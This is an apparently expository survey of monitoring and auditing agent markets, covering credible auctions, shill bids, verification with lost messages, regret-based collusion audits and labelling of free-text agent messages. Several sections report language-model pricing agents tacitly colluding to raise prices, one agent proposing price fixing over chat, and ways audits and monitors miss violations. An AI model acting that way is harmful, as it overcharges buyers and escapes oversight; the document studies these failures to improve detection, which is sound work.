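If every message goes to everyone, each bidder sees what the platform sees and can apply the price rule itself. But broadcasting the bids one after another would let A wait for C's bid of 100 before bidding 95 as D, so all bidders must commit to their bids before anyone reveals one.

Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, analyse a second-price auction with this structure:

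1. Each bidder broadcasts a cryptographic commitment to its bid, which works like a sealed envelope, and deposits collateral.
2. The auctioneer announces the end of the commitment phase.
3. Each bidder broadcasts its bid and the random number it used to seal the envelope, so that everyone can check that the two match.
4. The highest revealed bid wins and pays the second-highest, or the reserve price if that is higher.
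5. Bidders who revealed their bids get their collateral back. The winner receives the collateral of those who did not.

The collateral is meant to deter false bidders. Without it, A could submit sealed bids of 70, 80, 90 and 110 under four names, wait until B and C reveal 60 and 100, and then open only the first three. C would pay 90 instead of 60. With collateral, A forfeits a deposit for the unopened 110, so the trick loses money if the deposit exceeds 30. A can still submit a false bid without knowing the other bids, but this has much the same effect as raising the reserve price, which is already at its optimal level.

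The remedy works only if the broadcast channel delivers every message to everyone and the auctioneer cannot delete, delay or change any of them. Chitra and colleagues suggest a public blockchain for the channel. If the auctioneer relays the messages instead, it can hide C from B, get C to open its bid, and then have a false bidder commit to a slightly higher bid in the exchange with B. B and C each see what looks like a complete and orderly auction.

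The commitments also have to be non-malleable, meaning that nobody can turn one sealed bid into a related one. With some schemes, a person who sees a sealed bid of 100 can produce a sealed bid of 99 without knowing either amount. The false bidder would then bid exactly 1 less than the winner, and open its own bid once C had opened the first.

Finally, very high values must not be too likely. Chitra and colleagues prove that the auction is credible for distributions where, for some α > 0, the expression from the regularity condition rises by at least α per unit of value. They also give a distribution with α = 0 for which the auction is not credible.

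All the opened bids become public, which some bidders will not accept. According to Akbarpour and Li, recent spectrum auctions in Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland kept the losing bids secret even after the auctions ended. Cryptographic proofs can show that an auctioneer followed the rules without disclosing the bids, but they need shared infrastructure, and bidders have to be persuaded that it works. These proofs also do not show that two names belong to different owners.

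### Formats that make shill bids pointless

Komo and colleagues ask which auctions give a seller no reason to submit shill bids. They call an auction weakly shill-proof if shill bids bring no profit on average, and strongly shill-proof if they bring none even to a seller who knows every bidder's value. Shill-proofness differs from credibility, which concerns whether the auctioneer truthfully reports the actions of real bidders.

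In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody claims the item. A shill who claims it ends the auction and leaves the seller with the item and no revenue, so the seller can't profit from shilling even by knowing the other bidders' values. Komo and colleagues prove that the Dutch auction, with a suitable reserve price, is the only optimal and strongly shill-proof format among auctions in which everyone sees every action. However, the auction takes many rounds, and bidders have to guess how long to wait before claiming the item.

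The ascending auction with an optimal reserve is weakly shill-proof under assumptions like those of the trilemma. But a seller who has learned that C's value is 100, perhaps from C's bids in earlier auctions, could still use D to push the price to 99. Shill bids can also be profitable without such knowledge if the bidders' values are strongly correlated, because the seller can then learn something about C's value from how long B stays in the auction. Komo and colleagues suspect that bidders' values for art are correlated in this way.

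An optimal auction can have any two of these three properties, but not all of them: each bidder acts only once, truthful bidding is an equilibrium whatever the other bidders' values are, and the auction is weakly shill-proof.

### Messages in an unknown order

An observer may see every message and still not know the order in which the agents sent them. The observation function then deletes the order, and the knowledge-based verdict considers every order compatible with the log. If the log contains a bid by C and an award to C, and either could have come first, the rule that every award follows a bid is undecided. If the award includes the number of C's bid, only one order is possible and the rule is true. The order of two bids that both came before the award does not affect the verdict.

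A monitor that treats the order in which messages arrive as their real order risks false alarms like those in the English auction with more than 500 bidders.

### Lost messages

A gap is a point in the trace where the monitor detects that one message is missing but cannot identify which one. If the monitor received a bid before an award, a message lost between them does not change the verdict. If the only message before the award is the missing one, it may or may not have been a bid, so the verdict is undecided.

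Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, go further and estimate what the missing message was. They start with an ordinary trace expression and, for each set of messages the protocol may allow at some point, specify the probability of each message in the set. The monitor keeps a list of possible states, each consisting of the rest of the protocol, a probability and an assumed history. When a message arrives, the monitor drops the states that do not allow it. When a message is missing, the monitor splits each state into one new state for each message allowed there, and multiplies the state's probability by the message's.

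The following example simplifies theirs and puts market messages in place of the originals. After an offer, the next message is a bid by C (probability 0.7) or a withdrawal of the offer (0.3). After a bid, the seller awards the item (0.6) or rejects the bid (0.4). After a withdrawal, it makes a new offer (0.3) or closes the auction (0.7). If the monitor misses two messages in a row, it has four states:

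| Assumed messages | Probability |
|---|---|
| bid, award | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| bid, rejection | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| withdrawal, new offer | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| withdrawal, closing | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

Suppose instead that the monitor misses one message and then sees an award. Only the state with the bid allows an award, so one state remains, with probability 0.7. Ancona and colleagues point out that this probability should not be raised to 1, because the lost message may have been a withdrawal, which would make the award a violation. If the monitor had seen a payment directly after the gap, no state would remain. The agents would have broken the protocol whatever the lost message was, so the monitor would return the verdict false without using probabilities.

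A second version of the method also multiplies in the probabilities of observed messages, so a gap followed by an award gets 0.42, the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence. This agrees with the standard calculation for hidden Markov models, which describe processes whose states one cannot observe directly, so such a model can supply the probabilities.

### Why the verdict depends on the model

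Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2022), in *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps*, add up the probabilities of the remaining states to obtain the probability that the agents obeyed the protocol. In the example, a gap followed by a lawful award scores at most 0.7, whereas two gaps score 0.42 + 0.28 + 0.09 + 0.21 = 1. Losing the award message would improve the seller's score because the model fills gaps only with permitted messages. The paper acknowledges that a violation inside a gap may never be discovered if everything after it looks normal.

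To estimate how likely it is that the award was a violation, one has to assume how often sellers cheat. Let w be the probability that the lost message was a withdrawal, and v the probability that a seller who has withdrawn an offer awards the item anyway. Given a gap and then an award, the probability of a violation is

w·v / (w·v + (1 − w)·0.6)

| w | v | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
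| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 57% |

The log is the same in all three rows. A market could use these figures to decide which auctions to investigate, but a seller accused based on the last row could reasonably ask where the 0.8 and 0.2 came from.

The method also requires a count of the messages the monitor missed, since each gap stands for exactly one message. Serial numbers from the platform would provide this count. Partial information about a lost message also helps. If the monitor can detect that C sent A a message but cannot read it, it can rule out the withdrawal, which only A could have sent. When several observers' logs disagree, Ancona and colleagues keep the events on which all the logs agree and replace the others with gaps.

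Every gap can multiply the number of states, so the 2022 paper divides the work among several monitors, each responsible for some of the agents. If one monitor narrows the lost message down to a bid or a withdrawal, and another narrows it down to a withdrawal or an inquiry, combining their results leaves only the withdrawal. This works only if all monitors register each gap at the same time, which the paper calls a serious limitation.

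An operator could estimate the probabilities from old logs with few gaps. But those logs cover only agents that traded in the past, and a newcomer to an open market may behave differently. Old logs also leave out any cheating their observers could not see, so an estimate of v from them is likely to be too low.

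## Collusion and other properties that no single trace shows

Even an observer who sees every message cannot settle some accusations from the log of one auction. For example, whether a seller favours bidder B over bidder C depends on what the seller would have done if the two had swapped bids, and that would be a different run.

### Properties of sets of traces

A trace property is a set P of permitted traces. A market satisfies it if every trace the market can produce is in P, so a monitor can check traces one at a time. In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced hyperproperties, which are sets of permitted sets of traces. A market satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all traces the market can produce is one of the permitted sets. Every trace property P can be expressed as a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, but many hyperproperties cannot be expressed as trace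 properties.

Equal treatment of bidders is an example. Let "swap" exchange the names B and C wherever they occur. The requirement is

for all traces u and w: bids(w) = swap(bids(u)) ⇒ result(w) = swap(result(u))

Suppose a seller offers identical items one after another. It has a secret reserve price and has promised to keep it the same throughout.

| Auction | B's bid | C's bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
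| 1 | 6 | 5 | B wins and pays 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | no sale |

Neither auction is suspicious alone, because the first fits any reserve up to 6 and the second fits any reserve above 6. Together they show unequal treatment, since C should have won the second auction with the same bid that won B the first. If the seller could change its reserve between auctions, the pair would again have an innocent explanation. Comparing two traces can therefore establish unequal treatment only if we can be sure that nothing else relevant changed between them.

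If B and C tie with bids of 5, swapping their names leaves the bids unchanged, so an award to either of them violates the formula when we compare the trace with itself. The rule must therefore exclude ties or require a fair lottery, and one pair of traces cannot show that a lottery is unfair.

No finite number of clean pairs proves equal treatment. With 100 possible prices and two bidders, there are 9,900 combinations of unequal bids. A seller could pass all of them and still discriminate in the next auction, or discriminate only against a bidder who has not yet joined. Observing every combination would prove equal treatment only if the seller's program were fixed, deterministic and without memory, which an outsider cannot establish.

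Some hyperproperties can be neither confirmed nor refuted from a finite set of traces. Opacity, for example, fails only if some run with the secret has no matching run without it that looks the same to an observer. A finite set of traces cannot show this failure, because the matching run may be possible even if it hasn't happened yet.

### Strategy-proofness and truthful bids

Checking whether an auction is strategy-proof requires knowing what a bidder would have gained with a different bid. Suppose B bids 5 and C bids 6, and C wins and pays 5. The price fits a second-price rule, which is strategy-proof. It also fits a rule under which the winner pays 1 less than its bid. That rule is not strategy-proof, because a bidder who values the item at 6 would do better to bid 5.5 and pay 4.5.

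A second auction in which only C's bid differs could distinguish the two rules, but such pairs of auctions occur in markets only by chance. An operator could create them with test accounts, but their bids would enter the live market, so the check would no longer be non-intrusive.

If the auction rule is public, a proof can replace the missing runs. In a second-price auction, let v be C's value for the item and m the highest of the other bids.

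- If v > m, every bid above m wins at the same price m and gains v − m, while a bid below m gains nothing.
- If v < m, C could win only by paying more than v, so losing is better.
- If v = m, C gains nothing either way.

Bidding v is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever v and m are. The proof covers the published rule. Whether each auction applied that rule is a trace property. A monitor with the full log can check it, but a bidder who sees only its own messages generally cannot.

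Truthful bidding cannot be observed because the trace does not contain the bidder's value for the item. One trace would be enough to check whether C bid truthfully if it included C's value. Without that value, C's bid of 6 looks the same whether the item is worth 6 or 8 to C. A strategy-proof rule gives C a reason to bid truthfully, but an observer still cannot tell whether C did.

### One price record, two explanations

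When sellers post prices, each price is a bid for the buyer's business. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two sellers. A buyer values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one with the larger surplus (value minus price), or neither if both surpluses are negative. With unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20, the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The sellers earn more in total if they collude on prices of about 0.60 and 0.66.

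Suppose a log shows prices of 0.60 and 0.66, round after round. One can work backwards to find the costs at which each price would be the best reply to the other.

| Explanation of the prices 0.60 and 0.66 | Seller 1's cost | Seller 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| The sellers collude. | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Each seller maximises its own profit, given the other's price. | about 0.26 | about 0.38 |

The messages are identical in both cases. Buyers pay the posted price, nobody misses a deadline, and every rule about a single sale holds.

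Collusion is sometimes easy to detect because the agents discuss it openly. In the simulated market described in the forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, language-model agents could use a chat channel, and one proposed to another that all sellers ask 63 in the next cycle. A monitor that reads the chat can find such a proposal in a single trace, unless the agents use coded messages.

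Agents can also reach high prices with no channel except the prices themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed this for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run reward. The simulated sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price. After a price cut, they punished the seller responsible for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. This would not be illegal under the prevailing reading of American antitrust law, which requires an express agreement for liability. Hartline and colleagues therefore propose judging sellers by their prices and sales.

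### Calibrated regret

Hartline and colleagues start from the idea that a seller is not colluding if it does the best it can against the market it faces. A colluding seller passes up profit it could have made by undercutting, and calibrated regret measures that lost profit.

Let pₜ be the seller's price in round t, c its cost per unit, and xₜ(p) the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p, with all other sellers' prices unchanged. A remapping σ replaces each price with another, or with itself, in every round where the seller used it. Over N rounds, the calibrated regret is

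R(c) = max over σ of (1/N) · Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ)]

The regulator knows only a range of possible values for the cost c. The seller is plausibly non-collusive if, for at least one cost in the range, R(c) tends to zero as N grows. For a finite record, the test uses the smallest value of R(c) over the range, called the plausible regret.

In an example with two prices, 8 and 10, the seller charges 10 in busy rounds, when its rival also charges 10, and 8 in quiet rounds. Sales are shares of the largest possible quantity.

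| Rounds | Price charged | Sales at 8 | Sales at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 busy | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 quiet | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the cost is 4, a busy round earns (10 − 4) · 0.5 = 3.0 but would have earned (8 − 4) · 0.9 = 3.6 at the lower price. A quiet round earns 2.0 and would have earned 0.6 at the higher price. There are four possible remappings of the two prices.

| Remapping | Average profit | Gain |
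|---|---|---|
| keep both prices | 2.60 | 0 |
| replace 10 with 8 | 2.96 | 0.36 |
| replace 8 with 10 | 2.04 | −0.56 |
| exchange the two | 2.40 | −0.20 |

The calibrated regret is 0.36. Repeating the calculation for other costs gives 0.12 at a cost of 5, zero at 6 and 7, and 0.08 at 8. So if the regulator knows that the cost is between 3 and 5, the plausible regret is 0.12. If the range is 3 to 7, the plausible regret is zero, and the same record looks competitive.

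A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned over all rounds. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller can pass that test. In their example, seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as seller 2. No single price would earn more, because it would lose the extra profit from telling buyers apart. But the seller would gain by replacing 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

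### What the seller must record

An ordinary log shows what a seller sold at the price it charged. It does not show what the seller would have sold at other prices, so half of the sales figures in the example would be missing. Hartline and colleagues fill the gap by having sellers randomise. In each round, the seller's program must record

- the probability πₜ(p) with which it would charge each price p;
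- the price pₜ that it drew from these probabilities;
- the quantity it sold.

The auditor estimates the sales at price p as xₜ(pₜ)/πₜ(pₜ) if the seller charged p in that round, and as zero if it did not. Suppose the seller charges 8 in a tenth of the busy rounds. In those rounds the estimate for 8 is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and in the others it is 0. The average is 0.1 · 9 = 0.9, which is correct. The auditor can therefore use the random prices within one long trace instead of the other traces that the comparison would need.

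The price messages do not contain these probabilities, so the audit needs the sellers' cooperation, but not their code. Hartline and colleagues suggest that a seller could use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices as recorded. A program that never tries certain prices must also change its behaviour. To give each of two prices a probability of at least 0.1 by their method, the seller must pick a price at random in a fifth of all rounds. An open market could make this a condition of entry, but the check would be intrusive.

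The test has a regret threshold r. With probability at least 1 − α, it passes a seller whose true regret is at most r and fails one whose plausible regret is at least 2r. A sufficient number of rounds is

N = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k · p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest price and π the smallest probability that the seller gives any price. For the two-price example, take r = 0.05, α = 0.05 and π = 0.1. The formula gives about 197 million rounds, or some 370 years at one round per minute. A threshold ten times higher would reduce the number to about 2 million, but then a regret of 0.12 would no longer count as a violation.

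The formula guarantees the stated error rates in the worst case, so a typical market might need less data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, a 2026 text, also presents the test as a way to regulate sellers without seeing their source code, and its data requirement grows with the same square.

### Prices that a seller never tries

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that a seller choose every price with some positive probability. A seller may have good reasons to avoid a price, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. Their new measure, pessimistic calibrated regret, is the highest regret compatible with the data. For a price the seller never tries, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the nearest lower price the seller does try, since raising the price cannot increase sales. If the seller tries no lower price,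 the auditor assumes the maximum sales of 1.

Suppose the seller in the example always charges 10 in busy rounds. With a cost of 4, the auditor assumes that a price of 8 would have earned (8 − 4) · 1 = 4 instead of the actual 3, and counts a regret of 1 for each of these rounds. If the seller would have sold only 0.6 at a price of 8, it was right not to cut the price, but it may still fail the audit. The authors accept this and make the seller responsible for showing enough information. They also prove that no method that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret can be more lenient.

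The 2025 paper also strengthens the case against best-in-hindsight regret. Even when no seller has private information about buyers, one seller can steer another that uses a common learning algorithm into prices above the competitive level. Both sellers benefit, and both still pass this weaker test.

Both versions of the audit assess a single run, not the program behind it. Suppose a seller's program secretly flips a coin before the first round and then either competes forever or colludes forever. If the coin lands on "compete", the record is clean, and more data from that run will never reveal the other branch. Hartline and colleagues use this example to prove that one run's data is not, in general, enough to determine the program's regret. An authority with the source code could look for the coin flip. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) notes that the available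 tools depend on whether the authority has code and training data or only part of a price history.

### When the regulator does not know the costs

Hartline and colleagues tested whether uncertain costs matter in practice by letting two Q-learning sellers compete in the market with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The sellers could choose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95. Each of the 100 simulations lasted a million rounds. The sellers mostly ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55.

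| Assumed cost of seller 1 | Estimated regret | Compared with a threshold of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true) | about 0.012 | above |
| 0.30 | about 0.003 | below |

A regulator who knows the seller's cost would flag the seller, but one who thinks the cost could be 0.30 would not. The seller need not lie, since its program used the true cost and still settled on prices that would be reasonable for a seller with a higher cost. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating which costs are realistic in the market, which again requires evidence from outside the price record.

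The comparison in the table leaves out the margin that the guaranteed test adds for estimation error. These sellers tried a random price in only 1% of rounds, so each unpopular price had a probability of about 0.0005. At that probability, the formula for N gives hundreds of trillions of rounds, and after one million rounds the margin would be so large that every seller would fail. The experiment shows that unknown costs can hide high prices even when the estimates are good, but it doesn't show that the guaranteed test is practical for sellers like these.

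### Low regret and high prices together

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) argues that a well-behaved algorithm does not necessarily keep prices competitive. In its model, one of two sellers commits to an algorithm whose regret vanishes. The other then chooses a fixed distribution of prices and draws from it in every round. This second seller cannot make threats because it never reacts to the first, yet prices can stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price, and both sellers profit. When the first seller's algorithm has vanishing calibrated regret, some such pairs of strategies are also in equilibrium, so neither seller gains by changing its algorithm.

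In a small example of this, two sellers with zero costs set whole-number prices from 1 to 10. Buyers always choose the cheaper seller, and ties split the sales equally. Seller 2 charges 10 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. Seller 1 can charge 4 and always win, earning 4, or charge 9 and win whenever seller 2 charges 10, earning 0.6 · 9 = 5.4 on average. No other price earns more than 5.4, so an algorithm that learns well settles on 9. Seller 2 then earns 0.4 · 5 = 2 on average. Buyers pay 7.4 on average, although the goods cost nothing to produce.

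Seller 1 has no regret and would pass the audit, but seller 2 would fail because it could have earned 8 in every round by charging 8 while seller 1 charged 9. Seller 2 accepts this regret because seller 1 would soon learn to undercut a constant 8.

Hartline and colleagues give essentially this reply. The seller that steers the other has lasting calibrated regret, so the audit detects it, and prices cannot stay above the competitive level if every seller's calibrated regret vanishes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues likewise stress that both sellers must meet the condition. The reply is convincing if the audit covers every seller and the regulator knows the costs well. If seller 2 trades elsewhere, or joins the market without keeping the required record, the auditor sees only seller 1's record, which is clean.

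A seller can fail the audit without colluding, because a poor pricing program also passes up profit. Hartline and colleagues think it reasonable to prohibit such programs anyway, because good ones are available. Statistical evidence of coordination has a similar weakness. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that lawful and collusive conduct can leave the same trace, and that examining records one bidder at a time can miss coordination visible only across bidders.

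### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning sellers with language models. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each saw all past prices and its own sales and profits, and carried short written plans from one period to the next. Their instructions set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion, and the agents could not talk to each other. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Instructions stressing long-run profit led to higher prices than instructions mentioning that a lower price can increase sales. The results were similar with GPT-5.2 and in first-price auctions.

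To test why prices stayed high, the authors reset simulations to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plan with one about avoiding a price war, and ran them again. The new plans led to substantially higher prices. An outsider in an open market cannot make this comparison, because it requires two runs that differ only in the agent's plan.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using 21 runs for each set of instructions. Average prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first set and 29% with the second. The effect was in the same direction as with GPT-4, but prices were lower, and only about 5% of runs with the first set exceeded the monopoly price. A log of prices would not show which instructions an agent had.

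*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with reasoning set to the minimum. It tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each, again without communication. The monopoly rent in the table is monopoly profit minus competitive profit.

| Model run by all four sellers | Share of the monopoly rent |
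|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | none |

GPT-5 nano earned no rent because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. Buyers overpaid even though the sellers gained nothing, so a high price alone is poor evidence of successful collusion. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging slightly less. An investigator who looked only for the seller that raised prices would miss the sellers that profited most.

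Sellers that hold the monopoly price in this market have regret that the audit could detect. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each seller earns 0.20 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so holding the monopoly price means a regret of at least 0.14. That figure uses the true cost of 1. With Lee's demand formula, 2.05 would be the competitive price if every seller's cost were about 1.75, so a regulator who considers that cost possible could not object to the price.

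The audit would be difficult to apply to these agents for other reasons. They traded for 200 or 300 periods, far fewer than the formula for N requires. Each agent returns a single price, not a list of probabilities. Its owner could estimate the probabilities by querying the model many times in each period, at additional cost.

Garra instead tested ways to lower prices without first proving collusion. A warning in the instructions reduced pricing above the competitive level but did not eliminate it. Deducting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set random prices had the strongest effect, pushing average prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. Deducting damages requires estimating the competitive price, and therefore costs, while adding a seller requires neither estimate.

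## Turning free-text messages into events

The monitors described so far read messages such as "bid, item 1, price 6". An agent built on a language model may instead write "I could do 6 for the first one, if it ships this week." Before a monitor can check this sentence against a formula, somebody has to decide whether it is a bid and, if so, for which item and at what price. A mistake here can make the verdict wrong even if the formula and the monitor are correct.

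### From a message to a set of propositions

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) calls the program that makes this decision a labelling function. It takes the messages up to and including the current one and returns the atomic propositions that are true at that point. It may need the earlier messages because, for example, "Deal" is an acceptance only if somebody has made an offer, and the agreed price is the one in that offer.

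Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, splits the path from message to proposition into three steps:

1. An adapter converts the message from its original format into an event with an identifier, a source, a kind, a time and data.
2. A projection selects the fields that a particular monitor may see, or drops the event.
3. An abstraction turns the remaining fields into the propositions that the formula uses.

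Dropping irrelevant messages can change what a formula means. Suppose a rule allows at most six messages between an award and the payment. If the projection removes small talk, a payment that came ten messages after the award may appear to be on time.

Splitting a message into separate events causes a similar problem. "I accept, and here is the delivery address" makes two propositions true at once. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) points out that such facts belong at a single position in the trace. If the labelling program puts them at two positions, the "next" operator no longer refers to the next message.

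### What typed fields carry

A typed field is a part of a message with a fixed name and format, such as "bid_value: 6". If the market defines what the field means, labelling means copying the field's content.

Two protocols now carry much of language-model agents' traffic. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect an agent to tools and data. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A and that the Linux Foundation now oversees both protocols.

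A2A gives every task a state, such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected". It also defines Agent Cards, in which agents describe what they can do, and version 1.0 added signatures to make impersonation harder. But neither protocol defines a bid or an award. Albayaydh and Zhao propose message formats for bargaining and sealed-bid auctions that A2A messages could carry. These formats are not part of A2A, so a market would have to adopt them as an extension.

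| Market fact | A2A and MCP alone | With the proposed formats |
|---|---|---|
| whether a task is under way or completed | typed | typed |
| which tool an agent called, and with what arguments | typed | typed |
| the bidder, the price and the winner | no standard field | typed |
| which offer an acceptance refers to | no standard field | typed |
| a condition on a bid, such as shipping this week | prose | prose |
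| the state of the goods, or the seller's decision to waive payment | prose | prose |

A payment made through a tool is easier to label than a bid, because the software that executes it needs the payee and the amount in fixed fields. But a request to pay can fail, so a market monitor should set "payment" to true only when the payment service reports success. *MENTOR* (2026), which checks the tool calls of language-model agents, similarly evaluates its propositions on the call and, where necessary, on the call's outcome.

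Typed fields can also contradict the text beside them. In an example by Kekatos and colleagues, an agent amends the manifest of a medical flight. The cargo field still reads "cargo", and only the narrative mentions ammunition. In a market, a seller could enter a price of 6 and add in prose that shipping costs another 3. A monitor that reads only the price field would approve a payment of 6 without detecting the contradiction.

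The market's terms could make only typed fields binding. The monitor could then take the price from its typed field, but buyers could no longer rely on anything the seller promises in prose. Courts may also disagree with the terms. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

### Reading prose with patterns

The simplest way to label prose is to search for fixed words. Albayaydh and Zhao did this in free-text negotiations between two agents. Their program recognised an agreement only if the word ACCEPT stood on its own line and the division of the goods was written in a set pattern. For one of the two models they tested, the program found agreements in 27 of 30 negotiations. Albayaydh and Zhao then read the other three.

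| What the agents wrote | Correct label |
|---|---|
| One agent called a division "agreed-upon" but never used the word ACCEPT. | agreement |
| One agent wrote ACCEPT on the same line as the division. | agreement |
| One agent made a new proposal and added ACCEPT to it. | unclear |

At least 29 of the 30 negotiations therefore seem to have ended in agreement. An earlier, faulty version of the program found agreement in only 70%. The authors read only the supposed failures, so they would not have noticed any agreements the program reported by mistake.

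The third case is hard for a human reader too, because an agent cannot accept its own proposal. Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining format avoids this ambiguity by requiring each acceptance to name the offer it accepts.

Numbers are no easier to extract reliably. In the same study's auctions, the program at first took the first number in an answer as the bid, so when a model numbered its reasoning steps, the program could mistake a step number for a price.

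### Language models as labellers

A language model can recognise an acceptance in many more wordings than a fixed pattern can. One could also give it the whole log and ask whether the agents broke a rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with one in which the model only labels each step and a monitor evaluates the formula.

The logs came from three text-based environments, where language-model agents delivered packages, cooked meals or measured temperatures. The agents were told to follow certain rules about the order of events but sometimes broke them. The evaluation compared each method's findings, across 40 runs per method, with those of a monitor that received exact labels from the environment.

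Violations were detected more accurately when a model only labelled the steps and a monitor checked the rules than when a model judged the whole log. Small models that labelled steps matched or beat the most capable models that judged whole logs. In further experiments, the models judging whole logs became less accurate when the relevant events were further apart and when there were more rules or propositions to track. A monitor does this tracking exactly, however far apart the events are.

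The experiment is a good argument for leaving the temporal reasoning to a monitor, but it does not show how accurately language models would label haggling. The state of a simulated kitchen determines whether the agent has opened the fridge, but a market has no such state to determine whether "I could do 6" is a bid, and two careful readers may disagree.

TemporalGuard, introduced in the first section, also separates propositions from temporal reasoning. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as enforcing constraints on the conversation up to the moment of the check. Since such rules never refer to later messages, the monitor can give a verdict on each message immediately, but the verdict still depends on the labels of earlier messages. Suppose a seller may send an invoice only after the buyer has accepted the terms, and the buyer writes "I'll look at the terms." If the labeller marks this as acceptance,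 every later invoice passes the check.

### How a wrong label affects the verdict

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never outputs a wrong "true" or "false" if the labels are perfect. But even a small labeling error rate per message can make a verdict unreliable.

Take a rule of the form "never p", such as "the seller never bids". Suppose the labeller wrongly reports p in 1% of the messages that do not contain it, and its errors are independent. A clean trace of n messages gets the correct verdict only if the labeller makes no such error in any of them. The probability of a false alarm is therefore

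1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Messages in a clean trace | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Reducing the false alarms on 100-message traces to 5% would require the labeller to make errors in only about 0.05% of messages. But each alarm points to a particular message, and the labeller wrongly reports p once on average in a clean trace of 100 messages, so a person would usually have to reread only one or two messages to dismiss the alarm. The monitor must then be able to continue after a violation, and Alamdari and colleagues provide a version that resets itself for this purpose.

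In practice, labelling errors are rarely independent. If a labeller misreads a phrase that one seller uses often, the errors cluster in that seller's traces. Fewer traces then contain an error than if the errors were independent, but the same seller is repeatedly accused falsely.

The effect of an error changes if p triggers an obligation, as "award" does in G(award → F payment). Suppose a clean trace has 100 messages, and C's payment is message 90. If the labeller wrongly reports an award before message 90, C's payment still satisfies the formula. Only an error in the last ten messages can cause a false alarm, so the probability of one is about 10% instead of 63%. This protection disappears if the formula names the item, because nobody will pay for an item that the seller did not award.

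A missed award is now the more damaging error. Without the label "award" there is no obligation to check, so an unpaid sale raises no alarm. If the labeller misses one award in ten and makes no other errors, one unpaid sale in ten goes undetected. Missed labels are less of a problem for the rule "the seller never bids" when a seller bids repeatedly, because the labeller would have to miss every bid, whereas an award usually happens only once.

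The table gives the possible consequences for each label.

| Rule | Label | Reported by mistake | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬bid(A) | bid(A) | false alarm | undetected violation |
| G(award → F payment) | award | false alarm, unless a payment follows | undetected violation |
| G(award → F payment) | payment | undetected violation | false alarm |
| G(award → O bid) | award | false alarm, unless a bid came before | undetected violation |
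| G(award → O bid) | bid | undetected violations from then on | false alarm |

The last row is the most dangerous case because the monitor for this rule records only whether any bid has occurred, so a single false "bid" makes every later award pass. If the labeller mislabels 1% of messages as bids, and 50 messages precede an award made without a bid, it hides the violation about 39% of the time.

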